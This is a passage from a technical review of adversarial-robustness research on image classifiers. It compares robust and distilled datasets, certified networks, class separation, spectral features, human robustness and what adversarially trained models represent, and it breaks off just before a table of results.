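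The supervised encoder's 3.52% is also much lower than the 12.37% in the previous comparison, which used the same norm, budget and attack. The main difference is that the higher figure comes from a dataset extracted from a model trained against l2 attacks. The label-free encoders learned only from datasets extracted from models trained against l-infinity attacks, and supervised learning fails on those datasets too. None of these studies trained label-free encoders on the l2 dataset that had given supervised networks some robustness, so the failure across training methods may partly reflect a poor choice of dataset.

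The paper's wording seems to have changed to allow for some of this. An apparently earlier version, by Li and colleagues, calls the extracted features non-robust "in both in-paradigm and cross-paradigm senses". The other version limits the claim in its introduction to the cross-paradigm sense, and says there is no evidence of robust features in real datasets "with cross-paradigm transferability, at least not extractable". The narrower claim fits the results better, because 19% under AutoAttack is weak robustness but more than none.

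### Compressed datasets designed for robustness

The failures so far might come from the extraction algorithm, which imitates a robust network's responses without testing whether a new network trained on the pictures resists attack. Adv-KIP did include such a test, but it used a form of PGD that can fail when the model is overconfident. Researchers in dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic pictures per class, have kept looking for training data that produces robust models.

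Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, propose C2R, a method that attacks images during distillation and estimates each one's margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. Training then takes the images in order, starting with those that have the smallest margin under attack. An additional loss term pulls the network's representation of each image towards that of its attacked copy and pushes it away from the representations of images from other classes.

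The paper compares C2R with ROME, an earlier method with the same aim, and D4M, which uses a diffusion model to generate typical pictures of each class and has no step aimed at robustness. The table shows the accuracy (%) of a small convolutional network trained on 50 synthetic pictures per class for CIFAR-10. All attack budgets are measured in the l-infinity norm.

| Method | No attack | AutoAttack 1/255 | AutoAttack 2/255 | AutoAttack 3/255 | AutoAttack 4/255 |
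|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2R | 64.73 | 40.67 | 22.49 | 8.67 | 3.56 |
| ROME | 60.21 | 38.73 | 18.99 | 8.29 | 3.10 |
| D4M | 69.81 | 43.00 | 21.77 | 9.45 | 3.50 |

C2R beats ROME at every budget but is almost level with D4M, which wasn't designed to be robust. The paper reports an average improvement of 2.8% over earlier methods in its main comparisons, which use a budget of 2/255. At that budget, the advantage under AutoAttack for this dataset and number of pictures is 0.72 points.

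At 4/255, the C2R network's 3.56% is about the same as the 3.52% of the supervised encoder trained on a full-size robust dataset, but this may be a coincidence. The C2R paper cites a 2022 work by other researchers, not Croce and Hein, for its version of AutoAttack, so its figures may not be strictly comparable with the others.

Training the C2R network on more synthetic pictures made it more accurate on unmodified images but less robust. With one picture per class, it reached only 35.04% on unmodified images but kept 13.36% under AutoAttack at 4/255. With 50 per class, accuracy without an attack nearly doubled and accuracy at 4/255 fell by almost three quarters. A larger set may have room for more of the fragile features that help on ordinary images, or a network trained on only ten pictures may learn a crude rule that is harder to attack.

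### Fragile features or bugs?

Networks trained on robust datasets might still be fragile because they develop "bugs" of their own, or because they rely on fragile features again. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* tries to distinguish between these two causes.

The paper's test uses four extra networks, trained like the network under attack but from different random starting weights. A perturbation scores near 1 if it changes the four networks' average prediction about as much as replacing the picture with one from the target class would, and near 0 if it barely changes their average prediction. The paper takes a score near 1 to mean that the perturbation altered a feature of the data, and counts a perturbation that scores near 0 as a bug.

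The network trained on a robust version of CIFAR-10 was more robust at small l-infinity budgets than its result at 8/255 suggests. All figures below are percentages. The last column is the share of successful attacks on that network that scored below 0.10, which means they were mostly bugs.

| l-infinity budget | Standard training | Robust dataset | Adversarial training | Bugs, robust dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
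| 3/255 | 3.7 | 42.2 | 83.2 | 40.3 |
| 5/255 | 0.7 | 9.3 | 78.8 | 30.9 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 61.6 | 9.6 |

The 42.2% may be too high because the attack was 100 steps of PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class. On a similar dataset, Tsilivis and colleagues measured at most 3.92% with AutoAttack at 4/255, although they used different architectures and no augmentation.

At 8/255, bugs account for fewer than one in ten successful attacks on the network trained on the robust dataset. The paper concludes that this network has gone back to using non-robust features. To check, the researchers ran the extraction algorithm again with this network as the source. The resulting images looked like the randomly chosen starting images rather than the target images, as they do when the source is a standard network.

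They explain the relapse by entanglement. If robust features are built from many non-robust ones, a picture that keeps a robust feature must also keep its fragile parts, and standard training can use those parts on their own. On this view, choosing a network's training pictures cannot force it to rely on robust features, and the new network never did. Li and colleagues would therefore be wrong to infer that a model can rely on robust features and still be vulnerable.

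The explanation is plausible and fits the signs in the original experiment that fragile clues survived, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The four extra networks learned from the same rebuilt pictures as the network under attack, so a weakness that all five share might come from photographs in general, from artefacts of the rebuilding, or from the training procedure. The test would classify all three as features of the data.

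PGD also keeps changing an input after the network misclassifies it. At a large budget, a perturbation may start as a bug and then alter shared features too. The share of bugs would then fall even if the network still had bugs nearby. The rising budgets in the table are consistent with this. The second round of extraction doesn't have that problem, but the researchers judged its pictures only by eye.

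### What a worst case over training methods can show

The score for cross-paradigm robustness is a minimum over four paradigms, so it depends only on the worst result. Suppose that encoders trained on one dataset keep 50% accuracy under attack with three paradigms and 0% with the fourth, while encoders trained on another dataset keep 1% with all four. The second dataset gets the higher score. Adding a fifth paradigm could lower a score but never raise it. A minimum makes sense for someone who wants a dataset that works with any training method, but it is a poor measure of how much robust information the pictures contain, because one fragile method can make the score low.

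To correct for weak paradigms, Li and colleagues divide each usefulness result by the result on unfiltered images. They define the same ratio for robustness, but a supervised encoder trained on ordinary photographs has a robust accuracy of 0.00%, so the ratio would require dividing by zero. They therefore report absolute robustness figures, which don't account for what each paradigm can achieve.

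That 0.00% also confirms that we can infer little about the pictures from a low score. Ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs get the lowest possible score, even though the source networks became robust through adversarial training on them.

Allen-Zhu and Li's toy data would also fail the cross-paradigm test if judged only by its supervised score, even though it was designed to contain robust patterns. Standard training itself adds weaknesses, and the effect of random cropping suggests that it does so with natural images too. Li and colleagues themselves say that vulnerability doesn't come only from the data.

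A fairer test would train encoders adversarially on the rebuilt pictures for each paradigm, then attack them on ordinary test images. If the encoders became robust, the pictures would contain enough information for robustness, even though encoders don't learn to use it under standard training. If the encoders stayed fragile while adversarial training on the original photographs succeeded, the rebuilding would have lost information needed for robustness. At least contrastive learning is compatible with robustness, since one of the source networks in Li and colleagues' experiment was a robust contrastive encoder.

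The 2019 result now looks much weaker as a claim about extraction. Ordinary supervised training on a robust dataset gives about 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l2 budget of 0.5, and only with augmentation. Under AutoAttack at l-infinity budgets of 4/255 and above, robust accuracy is almost zero, and encoders trained without labels do no better. These experiments don't support the idea that robust features can be extracted from a set of photographs and then used to produce a robust model through standard training.

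A failed extraction doesn't rule out robust features in the photographs. In experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues, small networks adversarially trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs still classified between 19% and 35% of test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. That robustness must come from something in the photographs or from the training method.

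## Could natural images contain robust features that extraction misses?

Adversarial training on ordinary photographs produces robust networks, though researchers have failed to transfer most of that robustness through reconstructed images. By the formal definition, a robust network is a robust feature. If we can be sure that one of these networks is robust, then photographs contain at least one robust feature, whether or not anyone can extract it.

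### A robust classifier counts as a robust feature

With two equally common classes, a classifier with a true robust accuracy of R has a worst-case correlation of 2R − 1 with the label. To apply this to CIFAR-10, we split the ten classes into two groups of five and consider only which group the predicted class belongs to. Whenever the network predicts the right class, it also predicts the right group, so its worst-case correlation with the group is at least 2R − 1.

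*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a then-record 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. This would make the worst-case correlation about 0.47. But AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the true values could be lower.

A certificate doesn't have this weakness. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses networks in which no layer can move two inputs further apart. A perturbation of l2 length ε therefore moves the network's vector of class scores by at most ε, and shrinks the gap between any two scores by at most √2 · ε. If the right class leads by more than that, no allowed perturbation can change the answer. At the paper's usual budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, the required lead is about 0.2. One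 of the networks had a certified robust accuracy of 61.7%, which gives a worst-case correlation of at least 0.23.

No future attack can reduce that number. The remaining uncertainty comes from testing on a sample of images, and with CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images it is about half a percentage point. So CIFAR-10 almost certainly has a robust feature in the formal sense, at least against very small changes. The l2 budget here is less than a third of the usual 0.5, and an l-infinity perturbation of 8/255 can have an l2 norm twelve times as large as this budget.

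### How far apart are the classes?

If two photographs with different labels were almost identical, no classifier could be robust on both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this happens. For each image, they found the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the l-infinity norm. The table gives the smallest of these distances for each dataset.

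| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

An attacker can make two images identical by changing both only if the budget is at least half the distance between them. In all four datasets, the smallest distance is more than twice the budget. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, this is true only after removing a few training images, including duplicates with two different labels.

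Yang and colleagues then prove that separated classes allow a perfectly robust classifier. If any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can assign each input the class of the nearest image. An unmodified cat image is at distance zero from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is still less than r from the cat class and more than r from the others, so its classification stays the same. For CIFAR-10, r is about 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation limit.

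The classifier in this proof requires access to every image that could belong to each class. Yang and colleagues measured only the images in the datasets, and they acknowledge that their results don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution. With a finite training set, a new cat image may be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat, even if it is far from both.

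We can see how little the separation guarantees by asking how many examples this approach might need. Prach and Lampert prove that if a classifier is robust to l-infinity changes of size δ on images with d pixel values, then

37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d

training images are enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to reach 99% robust accuracy at half that budget, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With δ = 0.106 and d = 3,072, this is 37 × 10^3072 images. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but separation alone doesn't tell us that.

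Separation in the l-infinity norm is also easy to achieve. Two CIFAR-10 images are more than twice the usual budget apart if just one of their 3,072 pixel values differs by 17 of the 255 brightness levels. Most pairs of different photographs will be at least this far apart, whatever their labels. The classes do have some effect, since Yang and colleagues found that images are better separated with their real labels than with random ones. Still, the measurements mainly rule out one obstacle to robustness, and they don't identify a pattern that cats share and dogs lack.

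### Robust features from a graph of neighbours

In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) looked for robust features without training a network or using labels. They wanted a function that varies across the dataset but hardly changes when an attacker slightly perturbs every image.

Their method draws a graph with one node for each image and connects two images if they are at most a distance T apart. It then gives each image i a number vᵢ, choosing the numbers to make

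sum over connected pairs of (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

as small as possible. The numbers must have an average of zero and squares that add up to one, which rules out giving every image the same value. The solution is an eigenvector of a matrix called the graph's Laplacian, and vᵢ is the feature's value for image i. Further eigenvectors give further features. For a new image, the method adds a node to the graph and recalculates.

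Suppose the data form two clusters. Images in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart, images in different clusters are at least 10ε apart, and T is 6ε. The graph then has two separate pieces, and the feature takes one value on each. If an attacker moves every image by up to ε, the distance between any two images changes by at most 2ε. Images in the same cluster are still within 6ε of each other, and the clusters are still at least 8ε apart, so the graph and the feature don't change.

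For less tidy data, Garg and colleagues bound the change in the feature by

2√2 · √[(λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻)]

Here λ₂ and λ₃ are the second and third smallest eigenvalues of the Laplacian, and the plus and minus signs refer to graphs with thresholds T + 2ε and T − 2ε. The bound is small when the data split clearly into two parts and no split changes much as the threshold moves. They also prove a partial converse. If any robust function of the dataset exists, the spectral feature is robust too, at a sixth of the budget and with a guarantee that depends on the graph. They consider this result mainly of theoretical interest, because a useful guarantee would often need an extremely large dataset.

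Garg and colleagues experimented only on MNIST. They built a graph from 11,000 digits, took 20 spectral features from it, and trained a linear classifier on them. On large perturbations, one version of the classifier did better than a small adversarially trained network. The comparison isn't fair, though, because all the perturbations targeted the network. Attacking the spectral classifier directly would have taken an enormous amount of computation, and they note that a stronger attack might reduce its accuracy.

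In another test, they made a two-digit dataset from each of the 45 pairs of digits and compared the spectral bound with the errors of adversarially trained networks under attack. The correlation was 0.52 after they removed one outlier, so the shape of a dataset seems to have some effect on how robust a network can become, at least for handwritten digits. Photographs are harder for this method because two pictures can be close in pixel distance just because they share a bright background.

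### What people can recognise

Prach and Lampert treat human vision as proof that accurate and robust classifiers are possible. People recognise cats reliably, and tiny pixel changes seldom affect their judgement. If human vision has high robust accuracy on photographs, it is a robust feature, just as a robust network is.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on a small scale. AutoAttack made their best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team classified these attacked images and then the originals. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. Assuming they would have recognised all 7,371 other images, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, which means they got about 64% of the 2,629 right.

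Bartoldson and colleagues used the answers of the three people and GPT-4 to class 727 attacked images as invalid because they no longer seemed to show the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the human testers made the same wrong choice. So the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 leaves the true label intact fails for about 7% of the test set when the attack targets a very robust network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%.

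These human figures are only upper bounds on human robust accuracy, much as a network's accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy. The attack was designed to fool the network, not people. PGD can't be run on a person, and an attack designed for human vision might lower accuracy much more. The figures also come from only three people, who knew the project. They do support the view that most attacked images still contain enough information to recognise the object.

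Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far more computation could close the gap. They trained networks of several sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted the loss L to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the remaining letters are constants. (The full formula also adjusts B and E for the quality of the synthetic images.) As N and D grow, the first two terms vanish and the loss levels off at E. In terms of accuracy, the fit predicts a plateau near 90%, close to the human figure. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times what they used for their best network. An extrapolation this long is very uncertain, and the match with three people's scores could be a coincidence.

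A network could also match people near photographs and still respond to quite different patterns. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and changed it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. They then measured how many dimensions the resulting images varied along, using the participation ratio:

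(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

The variances are measured along the data's principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and equals the number of dimensions if the variation is equal in every direction. It was about 10 for photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class. It was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for images that a standard network accepted, and about 250 for images that the most robust of 18 networks accepted. Most of the accepted images looked like noise to people, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable horses, dogs or deer.

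The comparison probably exaggerates the difference for standard networks. Uniform random noise already has a participation ratio of about 3,072, and standard networks accepted it after only tiny changes, so the figure of 3,060 may mostly reflect the starting noise. The result for robust networks is harder to dismiss. Even they confidently accept many images that no person would recognise, so any robust features they use seem to overlap only partly with those people use.

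Other studies also give little reason to equate robust features with the features humans use. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models and found only a weak overall correlation between a model's similarity to human vision and its accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Too little data

Data can contain a feature that a model can't learn from the available examples. Prach and Lampert describe a toy result by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) for data in which each class is a Gaussian cloud. One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions.

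Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates. Each coordinate is the label times a fixed sign that the learner doesn't know, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner takes one example, multiplies it by its label and uses the result as its weights. Most of each weight is noise, but the small correct parts add up across the coordinates, and the classifier is right about 99.99% of the time.

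An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.5 gains from the full size of every weight, including the part that is noise. The weights average about 4 in absolute value, so the attack can shift the score by about 20,000. The average score is only 10,000, so accuracy falls almost to zero. If the learner instead averages ten examples, much of the noise cancels, the average absolute weight shrinks to about 1.5, and the classifier is right more than 99% of the time under the same attack.

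Every coordinate in this example is a robust feature. Its correlation with the label is about 0.20, and the attacker can't reduce this below 0.10. With one training example, the learner still learns a fragile classifier, because it can't tell the signal in each coordinate from the noise.

Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers in *It Is All About Data* and report that learning robustly from toy data takes more examples when the data come from Gaussian clouds than when each coordinate takes one of two values. They also warn that most proofs in this area use very simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions.

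Prach and Lampert construct a more extreme case. Every coordinate except the last is randomly +1 or −1, and a coin toss fixes the label for each combination in advance. The last coordinate is a tiny number with the same sign as the label. A classifier that uses only the last coordinate is always right, but an attacker can erase that coordinate. A classifier that stores the full table of labels is always right and also robust, but it can learn each entry only from an example of that combination.

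For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 coordinates. The 22 large ones have about 4.2 million combinations, so the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, a learner facing the attack can only guess, so its robust accuracy averages below 51% whatever training method it uses, even though a perfect robust feature exists.

Photographs are surely not this irregular, but Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same pattern. They trained certified networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 while keeping total computation the same. Each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5%. More data also helped on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Increasing computation on the same data helped much less.

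They then looked for large and small patterns in CIFAR-10 using principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The accuracies below are for standard networks trained and tested on images that keep only the listed components.

| Components kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
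| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

The large patterns generalise poorly, while some very small ones help a standard network a lot. When Prach and Lampert kept the first 16 components and everything after the first 512, a standard network reached 86% test accuracy, but one with certified training reached only 35%. They see this as a real-image counterpart to their toy data, with large features that don't generalise and tiny ones that generalise but aren't robust.

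This reading is strongest for the last 1,024 components. Assuming a typical CIFAR-10 pixel variance, an image's content in those components has an l2 length of about 0.2, not much more than the budget of 0.14. For the components after the first 512, the length is about 2, so their low share of the variance doesn't by itself make them fragile.

A shortage of data could also partly explain why extraction fails. The extraction algorithm can only copy what its source network responds to. If learning some robust features takes far more than 50,000 photographs, a source network trained on 50,000 won't respond to them, and the rebuilt pictures will lack them. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million images, nearly all of them from generators trained on CIFAR-10. A robust dataset built from such a network would better test what the photographs contain than one built from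 the sources used so far.

### Too little computation, or too simple a model

Even with enough data, finding the robust rule may take too long. According to Yang and colleagues, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) give an example in which finding a robust and accurate classifier takes much more computation than finding one that is only accurate. Prach and Lampert say that constructions of this kind often resemble their own, in which the robust coordinates determine the label through a rule that is hard to learn and a small extra coordinate reveals the label. If the rule has a short description, a modest number of examples may be enough in principle to identify it, but a learner might still have to try an enormous number of candidates.

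Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds with Simplicity*, argues that a robust classifier may need to be more complex than an accurate one. In one example, the first two coordinates are each +1 or −1, the label is their product, and the third coordinate is 0.01 times the label. A linear classifier can classify every input correctly using only the third coordinate. If an attacker erases that coordinate, the classifier has to rely on the first two, and no linear classifier gets all four of their combinations right. A small neural network can compute the product, so a robust feature exists even though a linear classifier cannot use it.

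There is good evidence that lack of capacity isn't currently the main problem for image networks. Prach and Lampert trained certified networks that fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly and robustly, yet did much worse on test images. They also showed that a single architecture can reach either 93.2% standard accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending on the loss function. When Yang and colleagues included the CIFAR-10 test images in a network's training data, the network reached 99.99% accuracy on them under attack. It could have memorised the images, so the result shows only that a network can represent a robust solution for a fixed set of images.

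Without that advantage, adversarial training in Yang and colleagues' experiments reached about 93% accuracy under PGD attack on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap. It raised test accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, but made no real difference to test accuracy under attack for plain adversarial training.

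A network that can fit 50,000 images robustly may still be too small for the full variety of photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the best use of extra computation is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate, provided the synthetic images are good. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that ten times as much data lowers the success rate of attacks by about 3.2% on average, while a network ten times as large lowers it by about 13.4%. This seems to conflict with Prach and Lampert's emphasis on data. Their experiments varied the amount of data while holding everything else as constant as possible, so they are better evidence of its effect on CIFAR-10. But they don't show that larger networks would be useless with plentiful data.

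The evidence for a computational barrier is less direct. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations applies to current training methods, and a better method might need far fewer. No experiment on photographs has shown that robust features are hard to compute in the sense used in the toy proofs.

### Concentric spheres

Sometimes a learner misses a robust feature that a person could write down in one line. Garg and colleagues describe a toy dataset by Gilmer and colleagues (2018) that consists of two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, one for each class. The distance from the centre is a perfect robust feature. If the radii are 1 and 1.3, a classifier with a threshold at 1.15 withstands any l2 perturbation smaller than 0.15.

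Gilmer and colleagues showed that a classifier that gets even a small fraction of the inner sphere wrong loses much of its robustness. In very high dimensions, nearly every point on a sphere is close to almost any sizeable region of it. With 10,000 dimensions, if a classifier is wrong on one in a million points of the inner sphere, a typical point is within about 0.05 of a misclassified point, however the errors are arranged. The classifier would look perfect on any ordinary test set but fail against perturbations a third as large as the distance rule can withstand. Gilmer and colleagues also found it extremely difficult to train standard networks to be robust on this data when the number of dimensions was large.

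The spectral method solves the problem with a modest amount of data. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about √2 · r apart. Connecting points closer than a threshold slightly above √2 therefore links the inner sphere's points to one another and leaves the outer sphere's points isolated, even after a small perturbation. Nearest-neighbour classification fails because a point on the outer sphere is usually closer to the inner sphere's points (about 1.64 away) than to other points on the outer sphere (about 1.84). So whether a learner finds the robust feature can depend entirely on the method.

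There is little evidence that photographs behave like the spheres. The argument needs points spread evenly over a sphere with thousands of dimensions, but Salvatore and colleagues measured only about 10 to 20 effective dimensions in the photographs of a CIFAR-10 class. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, a model can be wrong on one point in a million and those errors can still be nearly a full radius away from a typical point.

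## What do adversarially trained image models represent?

Researchers have found that the features inside adversarially trained networks often look much more meaningful to people than those inside standard networks. But a feature can look meaningful without being robust, so this finding alone doesn't show that the features are robust.

### Rebuilding an image from its representation

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) inspected networks with the same search that is used to build robust datasets. The search changes a source image until its representation (the numbers in the penultimate layer) is as close as possible to that of a target image.

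They compared two ResNet-50 networks trained on Restricted ImageNet. The standard one was 98.01% accurate without an attack and 4.74% accurate under PGD with an l2 budget of 3.0. The adversarially trained one was 92.39% and 81.91% accurate, respectively. With the standard network, the search often ended on a picture that still looked like the source, even though its representation nearly matched the target's. With the robust network, the result looked like the target, whether the search started from another photograph or from noise. This worked even when the target photographs showed objects outside the training classes.

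One possible explanation is that a robust network's representation changes slowly close to each image, which is roughly what adversarial training demands. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the search could move from the source. The search could match the target within a small limit in the standard network, but it needed a limit far larger than 3.0, the budget used in training, in the robust network. Adversarial training had therefore changed the representation at distances well beyond that budget.

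Engstrom and colleagues also searched for images that maximise a single number in the representation. In the robust network, maximising a given number produced the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes or red limbs, from different starting images. The test photographs with the highest values of that number contained the pattern too. In the standard network, the results mostly looked meaningless. Earlier visualisation methods often steered the search towards natural-looking pictures, which makes it hard to tell which parts of a picture come from the network. They did not steer their search this way, so their pictures are better evidence about the network itself.

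Still, many different images must share nearly the same representation, because an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and a ResNet-50 representation has 2,048. The search returns only one of these images. Salvatore and colleagues found that even robust CIFAR-10 networks confidently classify many images that look like noise. Rebuilding an image therefore shows that the representation keeps a lot of visible information, but not which information the final classifier uses or how far an attacker can shift each number in the representation.

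### Gradients that look like pictures

A network's input gradient measures how much its loss, or the score of a class, changes with each pixel value. The gradient of a standard network looks like noise when displayed as an image, while that of a robust network often resembles the input photograph. Researchers call gradients that resemble the input perceptually aligned.

The size of the gradient is directly linked to robustness. If the loss were linear near an image, the worst l-infinity perturbation would raise it by the perturbation budget times the gradient's l1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured this norm on ImageNet photographs. In Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, it averaged 3,892 after standard training and 37 after adversarial training.

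They then trained the same architecture with a penalty on the gradient's norm, without showing it any attacked images. They trained another version with a penalty that aligned the gradient with the edges in each photograph. The last column below gives the correlation between edge strength and the size of the class-score gradient at each pixel, both on a logarithmic scale.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack, l-infinity 4/255 (%) | Correlation with edges |
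|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19 | 0.00 | −0.45 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 56.16 | +0.56 |
| Penalty on gradient size | 77.78 | 51.58 | +0.56 |
| Alignment with edges | 76.80 | 35.02 | +0.61 |

The penalty on gradient size gave over 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with about 60% of the computation, but this result depended on the network's activation function. Under AutoAttack, a ResNet-50 trained with the penalty reached 6.82% accuracy with ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, and 30.00% with GELU, which is smooth.

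Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues conclude from the last row that image-like gradients help cause robustness. The rise from 0% to 35% is substantial, but the edge-aligned model's gradients correlate most with edges and it is still over 20 points less robust than the adversarially trained model, so we can't judge a model's robustness by how closely its gradients follow edges. The alignment penalty acts only on the gradient's direction, but it may also have made the gradient smaller, which would be a simpler explanation for the improvement. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also report that Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) aligned gradients with typical pictures of each class, which improved robustness on small datasets but helped only a little on Tiny-ImageNet.

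Other properties of robust gradients may be side effects. For example, adversarial training left unusually many tiny values in the gradient's green channel. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues doubled the weight of the green channel in the penalty on gradient size, robust accuracy fell from 51.66% to 51.38%.

### One pattern for a whole class

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, looked for a small set of pixels that makes a network assign almost any image to a chosen class. They take the pixels from a "canvas", usually a photograph of that class, and paste them onto pictures of other classes:

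mixed image = m × canvas + (1 − m) × other image

The mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. The search adjusts these values to raise the probability of the chosen class while keeping the mask small, then selects only the pixels with the highest values. In a standard ResNet-50, patterns covering 5% of the image triggered the chosen class about 60% as often as real pictures of that class did.

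On CIFAR-10, the patterns from an adversarially trained network had simpler, more solid shapes and less background noise than those from a standard one. Patterns from a network trained on a robust dataset also had less background noise, but some were missing part of the object, such as the body of a deer. Zhao and colleagues judged these differences by eye.

Their method also favours recognisable shapes, because it usually cuts the pattern out of a real photograph. Shapes still appeared on a plain white canvas, but when the search could alter the canvas as well, the ImageNet patterns no longer looked meaningful and gathered in the corners. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the altered canvas, which they say steers the search towards regions the network has learned poorly. That may be right, but it means the choice of canvas partly determines whether the patterns look meaningful.

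These patterns also provide little evidence about robustness to small perturbations. Pasting one onto an image completely replaces 5% or 10% of the pixels, a much larger change than the usual perturbation budgets allow. If a pattern makes a network classify a truck as a deer, the network has a weakness, and Zhao and colleagues themselves compare the patterns to backdoor triggers, which attackers plant in a model to control its output.

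### Why a meaningful picture doesn't prove robustness

Suppose we draw a cat using 3,072 values of +1 and −1, one for each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image. We then make a two-class dataset by multiplying the drawing by +0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to produce each image. A linear classifier that uses the drawing as its weights is right almost every time, and the gradient of its score with respect to the image is the cat drawing itself.

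An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) can subtract more of the drawing than the image contains. This changes the drawing's strength from +0.02 to about −0.011 and reduces accuracy to about 0.1%, so the feature isn't robust even though it looks meaningful.

If random values of +1 and −1, at strength 0.1, replace the drawing, the gradient looks like static. Yet the same attacker can only reduce the pattern's strength to about 0.069, and the classifier is still right almost every time. The feature's robustness depends on the pattern's strength relative to the attacker's budget, which a picture of the gradient doesn't show.

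The robust datasets are a real example of the same problem. Most of their pictures show recognisable objects, but standard training on them still produces fragile encoders.

### Reading a frozen encoder

A more direct test is to attack a linear classifier trained on a frozen encoder (a linear probe), much as Li and colleagues did. *ProFeAT* (Addepalli, Dey and Babu, 2024) did this on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. When only the linear classifier was trained adversarially on a frozen standard encoder, robust accuracy stayed at 0%. Adversarial training evidently couldn't produce a robust weighted sum of the standard encoder's features.

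A fully adversarially trained network of the same size was 60.22% accurate without an attack and 28.67% accurate under 20 steps of PGD. It lost practically all of this robustness when all of its layers were then trained further in the standard way. The photographs still contained whatever the network had used to become robust, but standard training did not require the network to keep using it.

Addepalli and colleagues also trained robust encoders without labels. They trained a new encoder to imitate a standard contrastive network on unmodified images while keeping its representation stable under attack. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on top of it, using unmodified images. The resulting model had 57.51% standard accuracy and 24.10% accuracy under GAMA, another gradient-based attack. Under the same attack, the network it imitated scored 0%, and a comparable network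 adversarially trained with labels scored 25.89%.

So an encoder can learn a robust representation without labels, as long as its training includes attacks. This makes it less likely that robust features are useful only in supervised learning, but it doesn't show whether the two encoders use the same features.

### Do robust and fragile features overlap?

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon tested whether fragile and robust features overlap. They suggest that a fragile feature might respond to an accident of the dataset unrelated to the object, or to a small part of a larger robust pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose within the shape of the whole dog. In the second case, the fragile and robust features are entangled.

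The paper trains networks on relabelled adversarial examples like those of Ilyas and colleagues, to get classifiers that rely on fragile features. One network learns from random targets and another from fixed targets, which control for the leak that Goh found.

They then ran the extraction algorithm on the test images instead of the training images. If the algorithm works as intended, only the source network's features predict the label in the rebuilt images. A classifier that uses only fragile features should then do no better than chance when the source is robust, unless those features are entangled with robust ones.

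The table gives accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. The column headings give the l2 budget used to train the source network, and a budget of 0 means standard training.

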